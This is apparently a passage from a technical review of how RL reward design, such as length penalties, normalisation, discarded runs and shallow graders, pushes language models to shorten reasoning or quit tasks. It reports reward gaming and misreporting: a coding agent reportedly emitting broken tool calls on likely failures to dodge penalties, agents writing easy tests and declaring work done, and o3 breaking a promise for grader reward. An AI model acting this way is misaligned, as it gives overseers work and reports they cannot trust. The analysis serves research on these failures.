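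The positive half of their claim has more practical support. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on eight maths problems that the models could solve at least sometimes. Across four benchmarks, the smaller model's average answer fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 and the larger one's from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger one, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. On the three maths benchmarks, both models became between 1 and 3 points less accurate, so some of the reasoning that training removed may have been useful.

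### Errors that shorten answers

The same kinds of error can also make a model stop sooner. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its short outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length, which Liu and colleagues blame for long failures, gave those short outputs the strongest push per token. This drove the model towards listing fewer objects and leaving its lists incomplete.

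The preference for short right answers can make a model less accurate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, works through a case with three possible runs on one request. One run fails after 100 steps (probability 0.1), one succeeds after a single step (0.1), and one succeeds after 100 steps (0.8). Dividing by length gives the one-step success so much weight that the long success loses probability. Some of that probability goes to the failure, so the expected update lowers the success rate.

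The reversal needs an extreme ratio of lengths. In this example, one success must be about 33 times as long as the other. The reversal can't happen if all successes have one length and all failures another. A biased update can also still lead to a good policy. When Schwab simulated a longer course of training, dividing by length reduced reward at first, but reward then recovered and overtook that of the version without the division.

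PPO has produced a sharper collapse. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) took a model that already reasoned at length and trained it on competition maths. A program checked the answers, with no evident reward or penalty for length. Soon after training began, outputs became much shorter and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues attribute shorter answers to the critic. Developers commonly start it as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to judge finished answers. Such a network tends to give unfinished text low scores, so the critic's prediction rises as the answer progresses. Training treats each rise as a better-than-expected result and credits early tokens with more of these rises than late ones. The researchers conclude that the model comes to favour the early tokens and so writes less.

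The last step of the explanation is the least convincing. A bonus for every token at a given position doesn't favour one choice at that position over another, and if an unfinished answer seems to improve with each token, that could just as well encourage the model to continue. The fix is better evidence that the critic was at fault. The team first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions settled. They also set λ to 1 when training the critic, so that the final score reached the early tokens undiminished. They could still use a lower λ for the policy. Together, these changes raised the score on the AIME, an American maths competition, from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either one hurt performance.

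*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows more clearly that a learned score can make responses either shorter or longer. The score was itself the reward, and it was lower for longer answers even when the problem and the outcome were the same. Training on the uncorrected score shortened responses by 35.2%. Removing progressively more of the score's dependence on length changed this to a 4.2% decrease, then a 12.8% increase, and finally a 33.6% increase under the strongest correction. Neither shorter nor longer responses meant that the answers had become more correct.

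### Equal weight for every token

Many methods have addressed this by no longer dividing by each run's own length. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists Dr. GRPO and GPG among the later variants that omit this division. DAPO, another successor to GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight, as in the AppWorld training by Pu and colleagues. But FlashREINFORCE, a 2026 method that learns from one run per prompt, still averages within each run, according to Schwab. These are all published research methods, so they don't show what the large AI companies use.

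Even without the division, answer length still affects training. A 5,000-token answer contributes ten times as many terms to the update as a 500-token answer, and a few long answers can dominate it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making updates noisier.

*Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the weights doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that GRPO compares runs that aren't comparable. A July 2026 paper that shares authors with it proves that no weighting by length can be both unbiased and length-invariant. In a simple case, an update that follows the true gradient of expected reward needs the same multiplier for runs of every length, while giving a long run no more total weight than a short one needs a multiplier inversely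 proportional to length. An update can meet both requirements only if all runs are equally long. Schwab notes that, more generally, whether a correct gradient is compatible with neutrality about length depends on the class of policies, and that a biased update can still point towards higher reward.

Ding and colleagues propose building training pairs of equal length instead of correcting the weights afterwards. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out comparisons between long and short attempts, which a model needs to learn when to stop. If long attempts succeed more often than short ones, the model can't learn that from pairs of equal length.

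Equal token weights also don't guarantee that training is neutral about length when different parts of a run receive different advantages. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights, taken from DAPO, and a second model that finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that training can give the sound reasoning before it more credit than the rest. In one setting, the sound part received the same credit as a right answer before the group's advantages were centred on zero. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way wrote 1,959 tokens on average and scored 64.0% on maths, compared with 1,506 tokens and 65.7% when the sound part received no such credit.

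Han and colleagues attribute the extra length to an incentive to write more before reaching the steps where mistakes are likely. The final reward was still 1 or 0, but the model could now gain by adding correct sentences that brought it no closer to an answer.

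## The view that length penalties pay models to quit

Long answers take time and money to generate, so developers often lower the reward as a run gets longer. If the penalty applies to every run, the dominance argument for continuing fails, because a failed attempt scores less than quitting. The penalty works like the one that led the corridor agent to take the bad exit, except that it counts tokens instead of steps.

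Suppose a task needs 40,000 tokens, success has a reward of 1, and the length penalty is 0.00001 per token, so the penalty for a complete attempt is 0.4. If the penalty applies to every run, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an average reward of p − 0.4. Quitting at the start gives 0, so continuing is better only if p is above 0.4. If the penalty applies only to correct runs, a success gives 0.6 and a failure gives 0. The average is then 0.6p, which can't fall below 0, so quitting is never better. If the penalty applies only to wrong runs, a success gives 1 and a failure gives −0.4, so continuing is better only if p is above 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29.

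The table gives the average score from making the attempt:

| Chance of success | Every run pays | Only correct runs pay | Only wrong runs pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| 30% | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The penalty per token is the same in every case, so the incentive to quit depends on whether the penalty applies to failed attempts. Quitting may also sustain itself, because a model that quits on tasks it could solve 30% of the time attempts them less often and has fewer successes to learn from.

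When the penalty applies to every run, the incentive to quit is usually strongest at the start. After 30,000 of the 40,000 tokens, finishing adds only another 0.1 to the penalty, and the break-even probability has dropped to 0.1. The incentive is stronger on longer tasks. At this rate, the penalty on a task that needs more than 100,000 tokens exceeds the reward for success, so quitting scores higher even if success is certain. The same rate takes only 0.005 off the score of a 500-token answer.

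Penalising only correct runs has two weaknesses. At 0.00001 per token, a correct answer longer than 100,000 tokens would score below 0, and so below a wrong one, unless the developer limits the penalty. The penalty can also favour guessing. If a guess now is right 50% of the time and the full 40,000 tokens of work would raise that to 80%, the guess scores about 0.5 on average, while the work scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

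### How a linear penalty shortens reasoning

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, prove that any fixed linear penalty makes the best-scoring length shorter than the most accurate one. They assume that accuracy rises with length up to some point and then stays flat. With a penalty of λ per token, the score at length L is

accuracy(L) − λL

The score is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly λ, the penalty per token, to accuracy. Another token adds nothing on the flat part of the accuracy curve, so the highest score must come earlier, while accuracy is still rising.

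The size of the loss depends on λ. Suppose accuracy at length L is 0.8 × (1 − (1 − L/10,000)²) up to 10,000 tokens, where it levels off at 80%. At λ = 0.00001, the best-scoring length is 9,375 tokens, with an accuracy of 79.7%. At λ = 0.00004, the best-scoring length is 7,500 tokens, with an accuracy of 75%.

The proof covers a penalty on every run, but penalizing only correct runs also shortens reasoning. The score becomes accuracy(L) × (1 − λL), which at λ = 0.00004 peaks at about 7,360 tokens, slightly earlier than with a penalty on every run.

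The two penalties have different effects on harder problems. If the whole accuracy curve is scaled down, it might level off at 20% instead of 80%. With a penalty on every run, the best-scoring length then drops from 7,500 tokens to zero, because even the first token raises accuracy by no more than it raises the penalty. With a penalty only on correct runs, the best-scoring length stays at 7,360 tokens, because scaling the curve multiplies the score at every length by the same number.

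Liu, Cao and colleagues propose to keep models from stopping too soon by rewarding length early in training and penalising it once accuracy levels off. But the penalty in the later phase is still positive, so their proof applies to it. They claim only that accuracy stays close to its maximum.

They also compared existing length rewards by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each one, using PPO and a set of maths problems. A method called O1-Pruner penalises all answers, while they describe the length reward of Kimi k1.5 as penalising only correct ones. The table shows accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets:

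| Test | No length reward | All answers pay | Only correct answers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.4% (1,310) | 81.4% (211) | 85.4% (739) |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 81.4% (2,771) | 74.4% (991) | 80.4% (1,692) |
| TheoremQA (university science and maths) | 32.3% (4,146) | 28.6% (524) | 34.4% (2,136) |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7% (6,961) | 26.7% (5,958) | 33.3% (5,159) |

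The penalty on all answers lowered accuracy on three of the four tests, as the view predicts. But it also shortened answers much more on those tests, so the loss may come from stronger pressure to be brief rather than from rewarding short wrong answers. The view also predicts that a model should quit most on the competition problems, since it usually fails there. Yet the penalty on all answers shortened those answers by only 14%, compared with 84% on school maths. The training problems were easier than the competition problems, though, so the model may never have had the chance to learn to quit on problems that hard.

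Liu, Cao and colleagues designed a reward that, late in training, penalises length more heavily in wrong answers than in correct ones. A separate model labels each token as significant or insignificant. The reward penalises correct answers only for insignificant tokens. It penalises wrong answers for those too and, once accuracy has levelled off, for significant tokens as well. This should favour quitting on hard problems, and wrong answers did shorten the most, but accuracy didn't fall. On the competition problems it was 33.3%, compared with 26.7% without a length reward, while average length fell from 6,961 tokens to 2,943. With only 30 problems, the accuracy gain is two more correct answers. Much of the text in the wrong answers seems to have contributed little.

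### Discounts and bonuses for stopping early

With a discount, each further step reduces the value of success by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount to define when a model should stop gathering information. In its medical task, one model questions a simulated patient, another decides after each answer whether to stop, and a third makes a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The value of stopping after t exchanges is the diagnosis score multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor.

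Stopping always produces a diagnosis, so it has some expected reward even when the model knows little. With a discount of γ = 0.95, another question is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 1.053. A model with a 60% chance would need to reach about 63.2%, while one with a 10% chance would need only 10.5%. A fixed penalty of 0.03 per question would require a gain of 3 percentage points in both cases. A discount therefore creates less pressure to stop when the model is far from an answer, which is when stopping early would give up the most possible improvement.

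The training in *CaRT* doesn't directly test this reward, because it mostly used worked examples. *CaRT* took conversations in which one exchange sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled the point just after that exchange "terminate". It then swapped the exchange for a less useful one and labelled the result "continue". A model trained instead on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever it had learned from the patient.

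When Liu, Qu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, they dropped the discount. The model earned +1 for stopping when the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 50%, or for continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. This training tended to make conversations longer. That fits the idea that models have less incentive to stop without a discount, but the researchers didn't run the same training with one for comparison.

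Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a discount in the training of a search agent. In a correct run of T steps with outcome reward r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i)

With γ = 0.99, the first step of a 20-step success receives 0.83r, and the first step of a 50-step success receives 0.61r. The last step receives the full r in both, so stopping gets the same credit in a correct run of any length. The discount reduces the credit for earlier choices that led to a long run. Moonshot AI applies it only to correct runs, so a failed search doesn't score worse for being longer.

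A bonus for stopping early can also be limited to correct answers. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a special stop token to signal that it has reasoned enough. During training, the system makes the model answer at each of these tokens, checks the answer, and ends the run at the first correct one. Only that stop earns the bonus, which is larger the earlier it comes.

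On four sets of medical and maths questions, reasoning fell from an average of 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.2%. A more ordinary length penalty shortened reasoning by a factor of only 1.4 and kept 97% of the original accuracy. These results suggest that a model can drop most of its reasoning without failing many problems it could have solved.

After training, though, the model in *ESTAR* can't end its reasoning until a separate classifier approves the stop. During training, a wrong stop doesn't end the run, so the model can propose another one later. A coding agent that submits unfinished work usually gets no second attempt, so the small loss of accuracy may not carry over to coding agents.

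### Cursor's penalty on effort

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, penalises effort in the training of its coding agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the cost as

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens the model uses for thinking, tool calls and its final message, the tokens the tools return, and the number of tool calls and turns. Running a test suite therefore increases the penalty through both the call and the log it returns. The constants k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. When q = 0, the penalty equals x, and when q is above 0, each additional unit of x adds less to the penalty than the one before.

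With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 at x = 3 and 18 at x = 99. Another unit of effort adds about 0.5 to the penalty at x = 3 but only 0.1 at x = 99. Cursor chose this kind of curve so that the model would finish easy requests quickly and still think longer about hard ones. The reasoning is that a developer notices a few wasted steps on a small edit more than on a job that takes hundreds of tool calls.

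The shape of the penalty curve also affects when quitting gives a higher expected reward than continuing. Suppose every run is penalized, whether or not it succeeds, success is worth 1, and a scaling factor of 0.05 turns the penalty of 18 into 0.9. At the start of a task that needs x = 99, the break-even probability of success is 0.9. By x = 50, it has fallen to about 0.29, the penalty still to come, whereas a straight-line penalty with the same total would leave 0.45. Cursor's curve therefore gives an agent well into a long task less reason to quit than a straight line would, but it penalizes the first steps most heavily.

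All of this depends on whether the penalty applies to failed runs. Cursor says it adds the penalty to the reward and mentions no exemption for failures, but it doesn't state outright that failed runs are penalized. If they are, the break-even probability is above 0 on every task. If they aren't, giving up without a solution never scores higher than continuing, as long as the penalty can't cancel the whole reward for success. Some values of q guarantee this. At k = 1 and q = 2, for instance, the penalty before scaling approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so a scaling factor below 1 always leaves a success with a positive score.

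A model can reduce x without quitting. *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits length penalties with teaching the model to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns without leaving out any work. Cursor also penalises the model for leaving to-do items it created unfinished. This lowers the score for one visible kind of quitting, although a model can avoid the penalty by never writing a to-do list.

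Performance rose throughout reinforcement learning, both on average and when Cursor counted the best of several attempts. The penalty therefore didn't cause widespread quitting, but an average can hide quitting on the hardest tasks. Later in training, Cursor gave the model more of the harder problems, identifying them partly by how many turns and thinking tokens earlier runs had used. A hard task that the model quit early would look easy by that measure, so Cursor could miss it.

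### The cost of drifting from the original model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model can otherwise find strange answers that score well without being good. The penalty for each token is a constant β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the current and starting models. Averaged over many answers, the total log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty, too, applies to every run, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. If β is 0.02 and the log-ratio averages 0.005 per token, the average penalty is 0.0001 per token, and another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 on average.

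This penalty differs from the corridor agent's. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so it gives a weak model no reason to quit at first. It grows as the model changes, but the model can lower it without stopping, by writing more like the starting model.

Quitting can itself incur a large penalty. If the starting model would stop at some point with probability 0.001, and training has raised that to 0.5, stopping there incurs a penalty of 0.02 × log(500), or about 0.12. That is as much as roughly 1,240 tokens incur at the average rate above. Quitting reduces the total penalty only if finishing the task would incur more than that. The penalty therefore mainly favours stopping where the starting model already had some tendency to stop.

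The penalty has this effect only if it is part of the reward, which it wasn't in the AppWorld training by Pu and colleagues. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes its KL term only as regularisation, meaning a restraint on how far training moves the model.

### When reasoning disappears

Under a strong enough incentive, a model can stop reasoning altogether. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on school maths problems. A wrong answer earned 0 at any length, and a correct answer of length L earned

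1 + α ÷ L^γ

Here γ is a constant that sets the shape of the curve, not a discount factor. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer gets a reward of 1.4 at 100 tokens, 1.2 at 400 and 1.04 at 10,000. Adding a few hundred tokens therefore lowers the reward substantially for a short answer but barely changes it for a long one. Every correct answer gets more than 1, however long it is, so length can never reduce its reward below that of a wrong answer.

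Before training, these models wrote a marked section of thinking before answering every question. Afterwards, the section appeared in 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME 2024. Ling and colleagues call this loss "Thought disappears".

The answers still contained some working. In one example, the response shrank from 265 tokens to 54, but the model still added two amounts and subtracted the total from a target. Accuracy also held up fairly well. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,816 tokens to 9,056 and accuracy rose slightly, from 54.7% to 55.7%. The model seems to skip reasoning when it can do without it. Every wrong answer earned a reward of 0, so the model could not gain reward by giving up on hard problems.

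Strengthening the penalty to α = 10 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 78.9% on MATH500 and 42.3% on AIME 2024, even though wrong answers still earned no reward. The reward formula helps explain why. With α = 10 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer gets a reward of 2 at 100 tokens and 1.1 at 10,000, so a 100-token guess that is right more than 55% of the time gets a higher average reward than a 10,000-token answer that is always right. At α = 4, the guess would have to be right more than 74% of the time. The model trained only on school maths, where short answers usually work, and it kept giving short answers on competition problems.

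The choice of algorithm can magnify the effect of even a tiny length penalty. Ling and colleagues used a method that compares each run with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When they tried GRPO, which does divide, answer lengths collapsed and they abandoned it. In a group with two correct answers of 7,000 tokens and two of 10,000, the rewards at α = 4 would be about 1.048 and 1.040, but GRPO would turn them into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. Cursor leaves out the division for the same reason. If the length penalty also applies to failed runs, the division magnifies length differences in groups where every attempt fails, and the shortest failure gets the largest boost.

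The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of penalties with and without a condition. The system predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks and purchases. Its developers trained several versions from the same starting point, with a quality score based on the shopper's actual search, the evidence in the shopping history and the judgement of another model:

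| Reward | Outputs with reasoning | Quality | Invalid outputs | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 97.0% | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 tokens |
| Length penalty on every run | 0.2% | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 tokens |
| Length penalty only on good runs that exceed a budget | 97.4% | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 tokens |

The penalty on every run seemed to work at first, when quality reached 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. With more training, the share of outputs with any reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell too. The model still wrote fluent searches, but it had learned to produce plausible guesses. It scored 0.806 for expression, above the 0.764 of the version trained on quality alone, but only 0.388 for matching the shopper's behaviour, compared with 0.762.

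Limiting the penalty to good runs brought the reasoning back, as the view predicts. But that version also didn't penalize reasoning below a set budget, so the comparison can't show how much of the recovery came from exempting poor runs. Like the maths experiments, this one shows a model abandoning its reasoning. It gives only indirect evidence about abandoning a task, because the model had to write a search query in every case.

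Later versions in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* adapted the budget to each request and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training. The last one also multiplied the quality score by a factor that shrinks with excess length, instead of subtracting a penalty. With subtraction, a short, poor answer can outscore a longer, better one if it uses few enough tokens. Multiplication takes little off the score of a low-quality run, so for graded work it has much the same effect as exempting wrong answers from the penalty. The final version used a median of only 14 tokens of reasoning, but it reasoned in 98.5% of its outputs and reached the highest quality of all, 78.6%.

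## The view that quitting pays where unfinished work goes unscored

Training can favour quitting even when longer runs aren't penalised, if the scoring misses some of what the model does. The model loses no reward when the developer discards a run, and it earns none for work that nobody checks. The clearest reported cases come from Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on interactions with live customers.

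### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor puts a version of the model into its product, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs evaluations on the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to emit invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by training on the invalid calls as negative examples.

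In the other incident, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and nothing penalized it for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall steeply if this incentive is left alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

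Cursor had already built a reward that scores doing nothing at 0 but favors acting once success is likely enough. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example that scores an accepted code suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and no suggestion at 0. Making a suggestion then has a higher expected score than staying silent if the user would accept it more than 25% of the time. If Composer's incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, asking must have scored at least as well as editing, however likely the edit was to succeed. A reward that gave bad edits a negative score and good ones 0 would have this effect, but Cursor doesn't say what the quirk was.

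The evidence for both incidents comes from the company's own account. That account includes a chart of how often Composer made edits, but no figures for broken calls and no comparison run that changed only how broken calls were treated. It also gives no evidence that Composer broke the calls deliberately.

### How a discarded action becomes more likely

If training leaves out every broken call, it can't reward one, so it isn't obvious why broken calls would become more common. The explanation below is a reconstruction, because Cursor hasn't published the algorithm it uses on live traffic.

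A softmax function converts the model's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so making one action less likely makes the others more likely as a group. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when a GRPO update pushes down a sampled token, it raises the raw score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability.

Suppose that on a hard task, the model makes a real attempt with probability 0.98 and emits a broken call with probability 0.02. Every attempt fails and scores −1, and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. Each failed attempt then lowers the raw score for attempting by 0.02 and raises the raw score for the broken call by 0.02, before the step size comes in. In 100 runs, the pushes on the broken call are:

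- from the 98 failed attempts: 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 upwards
- from the 2 broken calls, if they also score −1: 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 downwards
- from the 2 broken calls, if the system discards them: 0

When the update includes all 100 runs, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of a broken call cancel. Discarding the broken calls removes only the downward push. If each update then moves the raw scores by the average push over the 100 runs, the probability of a broken call rises from 2% to 3.2% after 10 updates, 7.2% after 20 and 55% after 30.

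The step size here is arbitrary, but the starting probability matters at any step size. A broken call that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 5,000 such updates to reach 50%. The model must therefore already make this kind of mistake occasionally.

A real model has many alternatives, most of which are other ways to attempt the task. Training raises their raw scores too, but lowers them again when the model tries them and fails. For example, suppose the model chooses one approach with probability 0.88, another with probability 0.10 and a broken call with probability 0.02. If both approaches always fail, the average update lowers their raw scores by 0.0176 and 0.002, respectively, and raises the broken call's score by 0.0196.

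On tasks where attempts usually succeed, the signs flip and broken calls become rarer. So the model can learn to break its calls only on tasks it tends to fail, as long as something in the text distinguishes those tasks, even if it has no information that Cursor discards anything.

### Discarded runs and the baseline

The effect also depends on the baseline. Leaving a run out of the update has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, as if it had scored exactly the baseline. Discarding runs with broken calls therefore favours those calls when real attempts score below the baseline on average.

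Training can favor quitting even when no reward is negative. Suppose successes score 1, failures score 0, and the baseline is the model's average score of 0.6 over many different tasks. On a task the model solves 30% of the time, an attempt has an average advantage of −0.3, which is worse than the zero contributed by a discarded run. Live training could easily work this way, because a user's request normally gets only one response, with no other runs on the same request to compare it with. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trains on a single run per prompt, points to a related weakness. When a prompt has both successful and failed runs, their updates partly cancel on the steps they share, and single-run training lacks that cancellation.

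If the baseline is computed only from the kept runs in a group, the effect disappears when every attempt fails. For example, if one run in a group of eight is dropped for a broken call and the other seven score −1, their mean is −1 and each has an advantage of zero. The update then doesn't change the probability of attempts or broken calls.

If some attempts succeed, the advantages of the kept runs still add up to zero, so they cancel at any choice all those runs faced, but not further along a failing route. In the earlier coding example with four runs, discarding the half-written patch left one success with an advantage of +1.41 and two failures with −0.71 each. After the failing runs take a wrong turn that the successful run avoided, every kept run at that point has a negative advantage, so a broken call made there and discarded would gain probability.

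*Composer 2 Technical Report* describes groups of runs on the same task in Composer's simulated training, but it doesn't specify whether the live training also uses groups. If the live training does, and the baseline is calculated from the kept runs, the two-action calculation can't explain what happened, but the version with a wrong turn still could.

A designer can also exclude a run's tokens from the update but still count its score in the group's mean. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does this for certain runs it calls void, including truncated ones. If seven failures score 0 and one void run scores −1, the mean is −0.125 and each failure gets a small positive advantage. The update then makes real attempts more likely and void runs less likely.

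### Whether to punish a malformed call

*PEARL* (2026), which trains a model to set up optimisation problems and solve them with a software tool, makes a serious argument for discarding malformed runs. It filters out malformed tool calls and incomplete final outputs because, it argues, a model trained to treat every such failure as an ordinary negative learns to avoid tools altogether. The model can make an invalid call only when it uses a tool, so punishing invalid calls makes tool use riskier. *PyVision-RL* (2026), where the model writes Python code to examine images, also excludes malformed runs to keep training stable.

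*AgentOmnia* (2026) avoids part of the problem. It discards runs spoiled by faults outside the model's control, such as a temporary failure of an outside service, and a model can't learn to cause faults it doesn't affect. But its list of such faults also includes timeouts during scoring, which a coding agent could cause by submitting a program that never finishes.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a training setup for software repair, gives a malformed tool call −1, while a valid but unfinished attempt gets the test suite's score, which is 0. The malformed call always scores lower, which removes the incentive Cursor described but leaves the risk that *PEARL* warns about.

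The evidence on penalties is encouraging but limited. *PGPO* (2026) reports how often agents took invalid actions in two environments that penalized them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the rate was 0.33% over all of training and 0.04% in the last 30 steps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 1.69% and 0.13%. Neither environment had a version without the penalty for comparison, and models may get better at formatting their actions anyway.

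Malformed calls can also spread without a discard rule. In an early version of *SynPlanResearch-R1*, the system replied to an invalid call with an error message and let the run continue. After about 40 training steps, small models such as Qwen3-4B often collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed calls. *SynPlanResearch-R1* fixed this by ending the run at the first malformed call and treating it as a format violation. So the spread of malformed calls in Composer doesn't by itself prove that discarding was the cause. Cursor's report that they appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail is stronger evidence.

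### When a partial solution already passes

A grader can also favour stopping early by checking too little. Suppose a developer wants a program that handles both ordinary and malformed input, but the tests cover only ordinary input. After ten turns, the agent has code that passes the tests. Handling malformed input would take ten more turns and carry a 3% chance of breaking something the tests cover. Stopping now gives a reward of 1, while continuing gives 0.97 on average.

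Under this grader, quitting now scores the same as succeeding, so the break-even probability in the inequality is 1. Stopping at the first pass is the best policy, even without a length penalty. The dominance argument for continuing doesn't apply to this case.

Occasional thorough checks can restore the incentive to finish. If the tests include malformed input on a fraction d of tasks, and the agent can't tell which, stopping earns an average reward of 1 − d. Continuing still earns 0.97, provided the extra work succeeds whenever it breaks nothing. Finishing therefore earns more on average once d is above 3%. If the extra turns carried a length penalty of 0.1, d would have to be above 13%.

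Tests miss a lot of what developers want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked correctly but that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Training that rewards only passing tests could teach models to leave such work unfinished, but the study doesn't show that this is why these agents stopped where they did.

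Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, come closer to showing a model learn to exploit such a gap. They trained Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Python problems. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how fully they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a solution, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the solution passed.

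With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. Its measured reward was high, but its solutions did badly on separate, better tests. The alternative, called MONA, trained each step only on that step's own reward, so the model got no credit for writing easy tests that it would later pass. Models trained this way had lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same scores, and the researchers repeated each with ten random seeds, so the difference is good evidence that the model wrote easier tests because it got credit for the later reward.

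The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues isn't direct evidence about stopping, since every run had exactly two steps. The setup was also unusual in that they told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and slightly penalized long code.

### Stopping at the check the agent expects

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, by Yuqian Fu, describes something similar in agents that do control when they stop. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of their own, and declare the task finished once those passed. The agents left edge cases uncovered and didn't meet the real requirement. Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

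In Fu's account, the agent guesses how the grader works and does just enough to pass if that guess is right. Fu doesn't consider this ordinary reward hacking, because the agents don't alter the tests, hard-code the expected answers or tamper with the reward. The explanation requires that the agent's beliefs about the grader affect when it stops, but a shallow grader during training could also produce early stopping as a habit in a model that has no idea of a grader.

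For that claim, Fu relies on research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward seeking as how far a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers measure it by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If each copy then shows the behaviour its grader supposedly prefers more than the other copy does, beliefs about the grader are influencing them.

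Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model also became more likely to side with the grader on coding style over training.

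These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants, but they don't show that this sensitivity makes models stop early. In the promise task, the model that thought the grader wanted the task finished usually finished it. Reward seeking should lead to early stopping only if the model also believes the check is shallow, and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary that belief.

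Another of Fu's figures comes from OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). During part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's output mentioned that this might be such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Fu acknowledges that the share stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding work. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about oversight or grading from outside the scenario, rose on both kinds of test. In one example, the model's reasoning included a concern that hidden tests might check other parts of its work. Such a concern could just as well lead an agent to keep working as to stop early.

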